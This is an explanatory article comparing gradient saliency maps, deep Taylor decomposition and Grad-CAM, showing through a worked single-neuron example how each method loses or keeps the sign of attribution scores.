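# Gradient saliency maps and deep Taylor decomposition: attribution methods whose scores are never negative

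## What a signed score says, and three ways the minus sign is lost

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input, such as a pixel of an image, an attribution score for its part in that prediction. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colour code, in which red marks inputs that raise the output and blue marks inputs that lower it.

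Two well-known methods give every input a score of zero or more, so their maps contain no blue. Gradient saliency maps come from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), and deep Taylor decomposition comes from Montavon, Bach and colleagues' *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). The two methods avoid negative scores in different ways, and a reader who mistakes one kind of map for the other will misread it. The difference is easiest to see on a single neuron, after some background on networks.

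### Class scores and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many image classifiers that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer has one output per class ("cat", "dog" and so on), called the class score or logit. Another function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, softmax preserves order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability.

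Attribution methods usually explain the class score rather than the probability, because the probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Simonyan and colleagues encountered this problem while generating images that their network would rate highly for a given class. They also tried using the probability, and got worse images.

The gradient of the class score contains one derivative for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass from the output back to the inputs, multiplying by the weights as it goes. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes through unchanged if the neuron's sum was positive and stops if it was negative.

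### One neuron by hand

Take a neuron with three inputs and no bias,

y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃),

and feed it x = (2, 1, 2). The weighted inputs are 6, −2 and 1, so y = 5. Let y stand for a class score. Because the sum is positive, the ReLU has no effect here, and the gradient is simply the list of weights: 3, −2 and 0.5.

Gradient × input, one of the simplest signed methods, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. On this neuron it gives scores of 6, −2 and 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises y from 5 to 7, which confirms the minus sign. With zero as the reference, x₂ is negative evidence, an input whose presence lowers the class score.

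Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the derivative and the product with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, equal to 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivative is nearly ten times larger for the second investment, and it is the right quantity for deciding where the next dollar should go. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The product is the right quantity for explaining where that total came from.

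Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations. They compared derivatives with scores of the gradient × input type over 500 states of the system. The signed values were uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Dropping the signs made them look somewhat related, with correlations of up to 0.35.

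The three contributions on the small neuron add up to its output (6 − 2 + 1 = 5), a property called conservation. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, lists conservation and a meaningful sign among the properties an explanation should have. In a linear model, weight times input has both. In a deep ReLU network, gradient × input still adds up to the class score if there are no biases, but generally not if there are.

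Even for a single neuron, an input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Setting x₁ to zero leaves a sum of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so y falls by 5 although x₁ contributed 6. Removing each input in turn gives scores of 5, −2 and 1, which add up to 4 rather than the output of 5. The score for x₂ is negative under both methods.

Conservation alone does not determine what the scores should be. If a rule divides the 5 in proportion to the absolute size of each weighted input, the inputs receive 3.33, 1.11 and 0.56. The total is right, but x₂ now appears to support the class. Bach, Binder and colleagues give this rule as a counterexample in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Every input gets the same sign as the prediction, which they write is "not a realistic interpretation" for many classification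 problems.

### A sign needs a reference and a class

The score of −2 for x₂ is measured relative to x₂ = 0. If the reference is x₂ = 2 instead, x₂ contributes +2 for the same neuron and input, because y would be 3 at the reference and is 5 at the actual value, x₂ = 1.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that every additive method has a reference, whether or not its user chose one. For gradient × input, the reference is the all-zero input. Ancona and colleagues defend this choice because a network's output for an all-zero input is often near zero, and call it "reasonable, although arbitrary". The meaning of zero depends on how the data was prepared. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so zero was mid-grey. Higgs and colleagues note that after the common step of subtracting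 the mean from each variable, zero becomes the average state. The scores then describe departures from the average, and a variable near its mean gets a score near zero.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, with hippocampus volume among its inputs. A positive score should mean that an increase in volume pushes the classifier towards "healthy", and a negative score should point to disease. A doctor can read the scores this way only if they know which volume was used as the baseline. According to the paper, the common practice is to keep only the absolute value, which avoids this problem but discards the sign.

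A poor reference can also produce negative scores that don't reflect negative evidence. In ReLU networks without biases, the reference that makes the scores add up usually lies far from the input, and Samek and colleagues blame this distance for "spurious negative relevance scores".

The sign of a score depends on the class as much as on the reference. If a network classifies photographs as urban or not, Samek and colleagues would expect buildings, cars and pedestrians to score positively for "urban" and trees to score negatively. The signs would swap for the other class. Converting class scores to probabilities can also flip a sign. Suppose the small neuron's output is the score for one class, and a second class also scores 5, of which x₃ contributes 3. With x₃ present, the classes tie and softmax gives each 50%. Without x₃, the scores would be 4 and 2, and the first class would have a probability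 of 88%. So x₃ raises the first class's score but lowers its probability.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. An input that contributes positively to a class's logit still gets a negative score for the class's probability if the exponential of that contribution is smaller than the average exponential of its contributions to the rival logits. In the example, the exponentials are about 2.7 and 20. Blue patches on an object that the network has recognised therefore don't prove that the explanation is bad.

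*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) makes the comparison explicit by explaining the difference between two class scores. The sign then shows which of the two classes a feature favours; x₃ would get 1 − 3 = −2. The paper does not use an existing variance-based method because its scores are never negative and so cannot show which class a feature favours.

### Size without direction

A gradient saliency map shows the absolute value of each derivative. For the small neuron, the scores are 3, 2 and 0.5. x₂, which lowers the class score, comes second and is four times as bright as x₃, which raises it. If the weight of x₂ changes from −2 to −4, y falls to 3 and x₂ becomes the brightest input. These are magnitude scores, which count effects in both directions but don't distinguish between them. Squaring the derivatives, a variant that Montavon and colleagues call sensitivity analysis, gives 9,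 4 and 0.25 and also loses the sign.

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to locate objects, and they expected to find them where a small change to a pixel moves the score a lot, whether up or down, so losing the sign is not a defect for their purpose.

Another argument for the absolute value is that the sign of a derivative is a poor guide to evidence in photographs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) uses the example of a ball. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, since darkening it further would raise the score, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, yet both support the class "ball". The paper found signed gradients useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset, and absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same is true of the small neuron. At x₂ = −1 the derivative is still −2, but the contribution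 is +2 and y rises to 9. A saliency map therefore loses the direction in which to change a pixel, but the derivative alone could not have shown whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

The direction is still informative. *A matter of attitude* (2023) objects that taking the absolute value discards it and mixes pixels that should get brighter with pixels that should get darker in one picture. It proposes drawing separate maps for positive and negative gradients, and reports finding little earlier research on what the sign in a saliency map means.

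"Saliency" can mean either the signed gradient or its absolute value, so readers need to check a paper's formula to see whether it keeps the minus signs. Sarpong and Commey write the formula both ways. Higgs and colleagues define saliency as the signed gradient, and so does *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that trace blood vessels in three-dimensional scans. In that study, a negative value at a point counts as a push towards "background".

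### No negative score at any step

Deep Taylor decomposition passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. The share that reaches a neuron or a pixel is its relevance. Montavon and colleagues require that the relevances in the resulting heatmap add up to the output and that none be negative. They acknowledge that the second requirement assumes no pixel contradicts the presence of the object.

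Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap with both properties consistent. If the output is zero, a consistent heatmap must be empty. For the input (1, 2, 2), the small neuron's weighted inputs are 3, −4 and 1, which sum to zero. A signed heatmap would show strong evidence on both sides, but a consistent one is blank, as it would be for an input with no evidence at all. They intend this, because they think a heatmap should show nothing when there is no object to detect.

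Deep Taylor decomposition also uses a reference, called the root point, which is an input at which the explained function is zero. The method's paper illustrates this with a photograph of a building next to a copy in which the building is blurred. In a deep network, each neuron has its own root point.

In the hidden layers, deep Taylor decomposition usually uses the z⁺-rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the positive weighted inputs. At x = (2, 1, 2), these are 6 for x₁ and 1 for x₃, so the rule splits the relevance of 5 into 4.29 for x₁ and 0.71 for x₃. It gives x₂ a score of 0, the same as an input with no connection to the neuron. The only effect of x₂ is to reduce the relevance to be shared from 7 to 5, which lowers the scores of x₁ and x₃. Because the rule produces only non-negative scores at every stage, no minus sign can be recovered from the finished map.

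### A cut at the very end

Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, loses the sign in another way. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average derivative of the class score with respect to the map's cells. At every location, they add up the weighted values of all the maps. The total can be positive or negative, but they then apply a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.

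The final cut changes the small neuron's contributions to 6, 0 and 1, so their sum is now 7 and no longer equals the output.

| Treatment of the neuron at x = (2, 1, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (signed) | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Absolute gradient, as in a saliency map | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| z⁺-rule, as in deep Taylor decomposition | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Signed contributions with a final ReLU | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

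The last row makes Grad-CAM and the z⁺-rule look more alike than they are. Grad-CAM includes negative contributions in its sum and discards only negative totals, in the last step. If three feature maps contributed 6, −2 and 1 at the same location, that location would show 5. A location goes dark only when its total is zero or less.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero with a ReLU because they were interested only in evidence for the class, and because negative locations probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this choice on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map and checking it against the labelled object. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is strong evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, but much weaker evidence that it helps to explain the score, since the test rewards a map for covering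 the object regardless of how the rest of the image affected the score. Another variant, which replaced the derivatives with their absolute values, did slightly better, at 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues discounted that result because the maps looked a bit worse and because most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test barely checks whether a map can tell classes apart.

The negative totals that Grad-CAM's ReLU sets to zero are easy to recover. Reversing the sign of the derivatives reverses the sign of every total, so the same ReLU then keeps the ones it removed before. Selvaraju and colleagues use this to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, such as the dog in a picture of a dog and a cat when the class is "cat".

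### Bright pixels and dark pixels

Ancona and colleagues left gradient saliency maps and deep Taylor decomposition out of their comparison of attribution methods because neither gives negative scores. They wrote that the absolute value makes it impossible to tell positive evidence from negative in a saliency map. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that the input holds no negative evidence, and they reported that this assumption fails on their tasks. They also excluded Grad-CAM, but because it works only for convolutional networks. Leaving out the two methods without negative scores made sense, because the comparison checked whether the scores of a group of inputs add up to the change in output when someone removes the group. Scores that are never negative can only predict a fall, but removing x₂ from the small neuron raises the output.

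Deep Taylor decomposition with the z⁺-rule can fairly be described as counting only positive contributions, since x₂ lowers the score and gets zero relevance. The description fits the method as a whole less well, because another rule in the same family shares relevance by squared weights and would give x₂ a positive score of 1.51. For a saliency map the description is wrong. The map counts x₂ in full, at 2 out of a possible 3, but doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the score.

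In a saliency map, the bright pixels are therefore ambiguous, because increasing the value of one might raise or lower the class score. A small change to a dark pixel has little effect on the score. In a map made with the z⁺-rule, the dark pixels are ambiguous, because a dark pixel may have played no part in the prediction or may have been the strongest evidence against it.

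## How a gradient saliency map is computed and what its numbers mean

Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on one class score, measuring influence by the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Even before they take its absolute value, this derivative leaves out much of what a reader might expect from an explanation.

### From a linear model to one backward pass

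They start with a case in which the ranking is easy. Suppose the class score is linear in the image,

S(I) = w·I + b,

where I is the list of pixel values, w is a list with one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. This is reasonable for pixels, which all share one scale, but not for inputs in different units. If someone records x₁ of the small neuron in units ten times as large, its value falls from 2 to 0.2 and its weight has to rise from 3 to 30 to keep the output the same. x₁ now looks ten times as important, though its contribution is still 6.

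The score of a deep network is not linear, so they replace it with a linear approximation around the image they want to explain, I₀. This is the first-order Taylor expansion,

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀),

where w now holds the derivatives of the score at I₀. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some neuron switches on or off, because the network is linear in between. The small neuron, y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃), has the derivatives 3, −2 and 0.5 at (2, 1, 2). As x₁ falls, y falls by exactly 3 per unit until x₁ reaches 1/3. There y hits zero, and below that point all three derivatives are zero.

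The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and pick a class. Simonyan and colleagues show maps for the highest-scoring one.
2. Backpropagate from that class score, before softmax, down to the pixels. This gives one derivative for each colour channel of each pixel.
3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. For a colour image, keep only the largest of the three values at each pixel.
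5. Do this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, and average the ten maps.

For the small neuron, the third step turns 3, −2 and 0.5 into 3, 2 and 0.5.

The fourth step discards both the sign of the derivative and the color channel it came from. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the map shows 0.5. It also doesn't show that brightening all three channels equally would change the score at a rate of −0.2. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes the general form of this step as a norm, which measures the overall size of the pixel's derivatives. A different norm gives a different brightness (the Euclidean norm gives 0.55 here), but norms are never negative.

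The method takes absolute values before averaging over the crops, so opposite effects in different crops cannot cancel. A pixel with a derivative of 0.4 in five crops and −0.4 in the other five gets a score of 0.4, although its signed derivatives average to zero.

Each map takes a single backward pass, and the network needs only images with class labels for training. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues mentioned that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010.

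### The 2013 localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an annual contest on ImageNet photographs. Entrants had to name the object in a picture and draw a box around it, with five guesses per picture. The researchers had trained their network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, with no boxes marked.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses saliency maps to draw a box around the object in a picture. Because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of the object, the method uses colour to find the rest. It takes the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background's. An algorithm called GraphCut then divides the picture into object and background by colour, and the box goes around the largest connected piece of object. The method repeats this for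 each of the five classes the network rates most likely.

The top-5 error, the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong, was 46.4%. The winner of the contest, which had trained on boxes, reached 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' own entry from the year before had also trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data, so 46.4% was a good result for a method that did not train on them. Some of the error also came from wrong labels. On the validation images, the correct class was missing from the network's five guesses 17.7% of the time, and a guess with the wrong label is wrong even if its box is accurate.

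The test is weak evidence about explanations. It shows that large derivatives fall on the object often enough to start a colour segmentation. A map could do that well and still rank the pixels within the object badly. The procedure also never used the derivatives' signs, so the result has no bearing on whether dropping them is harmless.

### Sensitivity and contribution

In Ancona and colleagues' investment model, a saliency map would show 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, although the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000 (misprinted as $1,000 in the paper). The map reverses the order of the contributions, even though all the gradients and contributions are positive.

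Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a local attribution because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the actual input. A global attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence relative to a baseline. They think people usually want a global attribution from an explanation, and they give adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a network fail, as a use for local attributions. The two kinds of attribution disagree even in their linear investment model, although Ancona and colleagues write that the two converge only when the model is linear. In a linear model, multiplying each derivative by its input does give the exact contribution.

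*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial, makes the same distinction using the example of a car detector. It points out that derivatives explain what would make an image more or less car-like, but don't answer the more basic question of what makes it a car.

In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a network correctly recognises a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, but the sensitivity map highlights the flowers. The map is correct about the derivatives, since changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the score, but yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still explains a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which would lead a student to conclude that this network recognises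 roosters by yellow flowers.

### Squared derivatives as a Taylor expansion

Montavon and colleagues compare deep Taylor decomposition with a sensitivity analysis that squares the derivatives. Squaring keeps the ranking of the inputs but increases the contrast. On the small neuron, x₁ goes from six times as bright as x₃ to 36 times as bright.

The squares follow from a Taylor expansion around a reference that lies a tiny step from the input, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. To get there, subtract from each input its own derivative times a small number δ. If f is the function to explain, x the input and ξ the reference, then

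f(x) = f(ξ) + δ(∂f/∂x₁)² + δ(∂f/∂x₂)² + …

There are no higher-order terms, on the assumption that the function is linear over such a short step.

With δ = 0.01, the reference for the small neuron is (1.97, 1.02, 1.995), where the output is 4.8675. The three squared terms are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.1325, exactly the difference between 4.8675 and 5. So the scores account for less than 3% of the output. The rest is f(ξ), which the method does not distribute among the inputs, and a smaller δ would make it even larger. Montavon and colleagues conclude that only the relative sizes of the scores are meaningful. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this remainder by expanding around a root point, where the output is zero.

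The expansion also explains why x₂ gets a positive score. The value of x₂ is slightly larger at the reference than at the input (1.02 against 1), so moving from the reference to the input lowers x₂, which raises the output. Each input variable's reference value lies on whichever side makes its score positive. The squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is 13.25 here. This sum measures how steeply the output changes around the input, and the output itself could be 5 or 500 with the same sum.

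Montavon and colleagues tried sensitivity analysis on a small network trained to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and 0 if it did not. Each image also contained a distractor, a digit from 4 to 9. Most of the score was on the correct digit, but it was spread unevenly across the digit's pixels. A considerable amount was on the border of the image, which contained no information. This is plausibly because border pixels hardly ever vary, so training does little to constrain their individual weights, and the derivatives depend on those weights even where nothing is drawn.

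### What else the map leaves out

The small neuron has the same saliency map, 3, 2 and 0.5, for every input that makes its sum positive. Doubling all the inputs to (4, 2, 4) doubles the output to 10 but leaves the map unchanged. Setting x₂ to zero removes its contribution, but its score is still 2. In a deep network, the map differs between images only because different images switch on different neurons.

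The scores also do not add up to the output. They total 5.5 for the small neuron whether y is 5 or 10, so the brightness of a map does not indicate how strongly the network favoured the class.

Multiplying the derivative by the input would fix both problems for this neuron, but *SmoothGrad* points out that if black has the value zero, a black pixel then always scores zero. If a classifier correctly finds a black ball on a white background, the map would still score the ball zero, whereas the plain derivative can give it a nonzero score.

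Another loss affects the derivative and the product alike. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and then stops rising. For inputs that are not negative, it computes

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Both derivatives are zero because the output is saturated, meaning that small changes in the sum no longer affect it. The saliency map and gradient × input are therefore both blank. Yet setting both inputs to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so together they account for all of it. Removing the inputs one at a time also misses their contribution, because either input alone is enough to keep y at 1.

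Saturation can make a saliency map darker as the evidence gets stronger. At (0.4, 0.4), the output is 0.8 and both inputs score 1. At (0.6, 0.6), the output is 1 and both inputs score 0. A dark pixel therefore means only that a small change to it would have little effect on the output. A large change to that pixel, or a change to several dark pixels together, might have a large effect.

Methods that compare the input with a reference can handle this case. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, passes differences from the reference back through the network instead of derivatives. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from the reference to the input. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5, which gives the correct total of 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores.

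According to Sarpong and Commey, a saliency map always gives a score of zero to an input that the function ignores, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same map, even if their layers work differently. The scores are not guaranteed to sum to any particular total, and an input that changed the prediction can still get a score of zero.

### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots, with bright and dark pixels side by side on the same surface. Researchers disagree about whether the dots are an error.

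Part of the cause is that derivatives in a ReLU network can jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, its output and derivative are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the derivative is 1. A deep network contains many such thresholds, and an image always lies close to some of them. *SmoothGrad* reports that the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated sharply when noise too faint for a person to see was added to the image.

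To address noise in gradient saliency maps, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. It uses about 50 noisy copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and finds the resulting maps easier to interpret. The paper is uncertain whether the noise in the original maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

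Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers had built new methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly tested. One explanation was that the scattered bright pixels matter to the network's decision. To test this, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch held no information about the class, and the network's accuracy barely changed. The saliency maps were still bright in parts of the patch, consistently across the test images.

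Kim and colleagues take this as proof that saliency maps can be untruthful, but whether they are depends on what a map is supposed to show. The derivatives are exact, and the class score does change slightly when the patch changes. However, the experiment shows that a bright pixel can't be taken as a sign that the network has found something useful there. Kim and colleagues suggest that networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs instead of filtering them out, and they cite reports that networks trained against adversarial perturbations have much cleaner maps. Since the maps are calculated the same way for both kinds of network, this supports the view that much of the noise comes from the network rather than from the calculation.

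More recent work supports this. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) examines whether the fine speckle is noise and connects it to how sharply the network's function varies, with ReLU networks as the main case. If that is right, a smoothed map is easier to look at partly because it describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Sarpong and Commey make this precise by noting that the average of the signed gradients over noisy copies of the input is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model.

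When derivatives are averaged over noisy copies of an input, the map depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. The average of the absolute values is not the gradient of any model. If one pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6 in four noisy copies, and another has 0.3 in every copy, averaging first gives scores of 0 and 0.3, so the first pixel disappears from the map. Taking absolute values first gives 0.45 and 0.3, which makes the first pixel brighter than the second. The formula in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the signed derivatives over 20 noisy copies.

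*SmoothGrad* recommends absolute values for ImageNet photographs and signed values for handwritten digits, based on what the sign means in each kind of picture. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) objects to signs more generally. It proves that the sign of a gradient-based score can depend on how strongly the method perturbs the input, so a negative score need not reflect a negative contribution. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had formally justified the usual assumption that it does. Adding scores computed at different perturbation strengths can also make them cancel, so the paper recommends squared gradients.

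This counts against the interpretation in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, where a negative gradient means that a point in the scan lowers the score for "vessel". It supports squaring less strongly. In the example with four noisy copies, squaring would keep the erratic pixel's gradients from cancelling out, which is an advantage only if their swings carry information rather than noise that should cancel.

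### What software returns by default

Libraries compute saliency maps differently. In Captum, a library for PyTorch, the Saliency function returns absolute values unless the user sets the option "abs" to false, and it keeps the colour channels separate. Xplique's *Saliency Maps* documentation follows the 2013 paper more closely, taking the absolute value and then the maximum over the channels. It also recommends explaining the layer before softmax. PyHealth, a library for medical data, also takes the absolute value and the channel maximum, but differentiates the predicted probability instead of the class score.

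MONAI, a library for medical imaging, cites the 2013 paper for its VanillaGrad function, which returns signed gradients. Its SmoothGrad function drops the sign by default, before combining the noisy copies. It squares each copy's gradient, adds the squares and takes the square root, so the erratic pixel from the example above would come out brighter than the steady one. The Gradient function in SignXAI, which includes code from the older iNNvestigate library, keeps the sign because it applies no postprocessing by default.

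Interpreto, a tool for explaining language models, differs most from the original method. By default, it multiplies the gradients by the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network), so its saliency method is a form of gradient × input.

The same confusion occurs in the research literature. The formula in Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 paper uses only the magnitude of the derivative, and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, from Montavon's research group, describes it that way. But in their survey of earlier work, Montavon and colleagues describe Simonyan and colleagues as multiplying the gradient by the image. Anyone who relied on that description would mistake a saliency map for a map of contributions, and in the investment model would credit most of the final capital to the smaller investment.

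## How deep Taylor decomposition shares out the output of one layer

The scores in a gradient saliency map do not add up to the output. For deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues first decided what the scores should add up to and which sign they should have, then looked for a procedure that produces such scores. The procedure works on one neuron at a time, so a single layer of ReLU neurons is enough to show where the non-negative scores come from.

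### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The definitions apply to a function f that maps an image x to a non-negative number. Montavon and colleagues interpret f(x) as the amount of some object in the image, such as a probability or a count, so f(x) = 0 means the object is absent. A heatmap gives each pixel p a relevance R_p(x).

- A heatmap is *conservative* if, for every image, the relevances add up to the output: Σ R_p(x) = f(x).
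- It is *positive* if no pixel of any image has a relevance below zero: R_p(x) ≥ 0.
- It is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive.

Montavon and colleagues write that the second definition requires assuming that the model "is devoid of contradictory evidence", so that no pixel counts against the detected object. Their reason for the definition is that an image with nothing to detect should get a blank map, not positive and negative scores that cancel, as the small neuron's do at (1, 2, 2). They don't argue that image classifiers actually lack contradictory evidence.

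The requirement that f is never negative matters because real networks often give negative class scores, and non-negative relevances cannot add up to a negative number. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues therefore promise a positive heatmap only for positive predictions. Applying the same rules to a negative score gives every relevance the sign of the output. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove this in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* for any rule that shares relevance in non-negative proportions.

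For some functions the assumption is true. In the journal version of the method's paper, Montavon and colleagues give the example of an output that is a sum of terms, one for each pixel. The terms are never negative, so no pixel can reduce what the others add. The relevance of a pixel is then the size of its term. If the term is zero at some value of the pixel, its size is also how far the output would fall if the pixel took that value. But they note that such functions are usually too simple for real data, and a trained network also has negative weights.

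A positive heatmap also has fewer kinds of score than a signed one. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which uses signed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distinguishes inputs that count for a decision, count against it or are uninvolved. The 2017 tutorial calls an input relevant if R > 0 and irrelevant if R = 0. By that standard, the z⁺-rule makes x₂ of the small neuron irrelevant, although removing x₂ raises the output from 5 to 7. The tutorial acknowledges that some inputs may contradict an uncertain prediction, and that a heatmap then needs negative relevance.

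Consistency barely restricts the choice of scores. Montavon and colleagues note that a heatmap is still consistent if it spreads the output evenly over all pixels, or puts all of it on the first pixel of every image. For the small neuron at (2, 1, 2), these heatmaps would be (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) and (5, 0, 0). The rule that Bach and colleagues rejected, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each weighted input, is also consistent on this neuron. Montavon and colleagues say that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm. Their algorithm is based on the Taylor expansion.

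### Expanding around a root point

Around a reference image x̃, the first-order Taylor expansion of f is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε,

where the sum runs over the pixels and ε stands for the higher-order terms. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and drops out. Each remaining term of the sum belongs to one pixel, and Montavon and colleagues take it as that pixel's relevance. They ignore ε, because most of its terms involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them.

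The relevance of a pixel is the derivative at the root point times the difference between the pixel's value in the input image and its value at the root point. A pixel with the same value in both gets zero relevance, however sensitive the output is to it. For colour images, Montavon and colleagues add up the relevances of the three channels, whereas Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest derivative.

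In deep Taylor decomposition, a good root point removes the object and changes the image as little as possible. The natural candidate is the nearest root, the image ξ that minimises the squared distance ‖ξ − x‖² among all admissible images with f(ξ) = 0.

The nearest root also guarantees non-negative scores, for a geometric reason. Think of the roots as a surface that separates the images where the function is positive from those where it is not. The shortest line from x to this surface meets it at a right angle. The gradient on the surface is also at a right angle to it, and points to the side where the function is larger, which is the side x is on. The difference x − x̃ is therefore the gradient times some positive number s, and the relevance of pixel p is

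R_p = s · (∂f/∂x_p)².

The result is a square, as in sensitivity analysis, so it cannot be negative.

A smooth function that never goes below zero is flat wherever it touches zero, so its derivatives at a root, and therefore the relevances, are all zero. ReLU neurons avoid this problem because they have a kink, with a slope of zero on one side and a nonzero slope on the other. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) place the root point on the active side of the kink, where the output is just above zero, so the derivatives are the neuron's weights.

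For a whole network, the nearest root is much less useful. Searching for it takes many evaluations of the network and may fail. Even if the search succeeds, the ignored higher-order terms can be large, so the relevances need not add up to the output. The journal version adds that in large networks the nearest root often looks identical to the original image, so a person cannot interpret the difference between them. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately, because a single neuron's roots are easy to find.

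### One layer of neurons

Montavon and colleagues begin with a network that has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes

h_j = max(0, Σ w_ij x_i + b_j), with b_j ≤ 0,

and the output y is the sum of all the h_j. They call this a detection-pooling network, since the hidden neurons detect features and the output pools them.

The relevance to distribute is y, the sum of the hidden neurons' values, which are never negative because they come from a ReLU layer. At a root point, these values must add up to zero, so they must all be zero. The derivative of y with respect to each h_j is 1, so each hidden neuron receives exactly its own value, R_j = h_j. The no-contradiction assumption adds no restriction here, since no hidden neuron can lower the output.

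The assumption starts to matter when deep Taylor decomposition shares h_j among the inputs, some of which have negative weights. Each hidden neuron gets its own root point, so a pixel can have a different reference value for each neuron it feeds.

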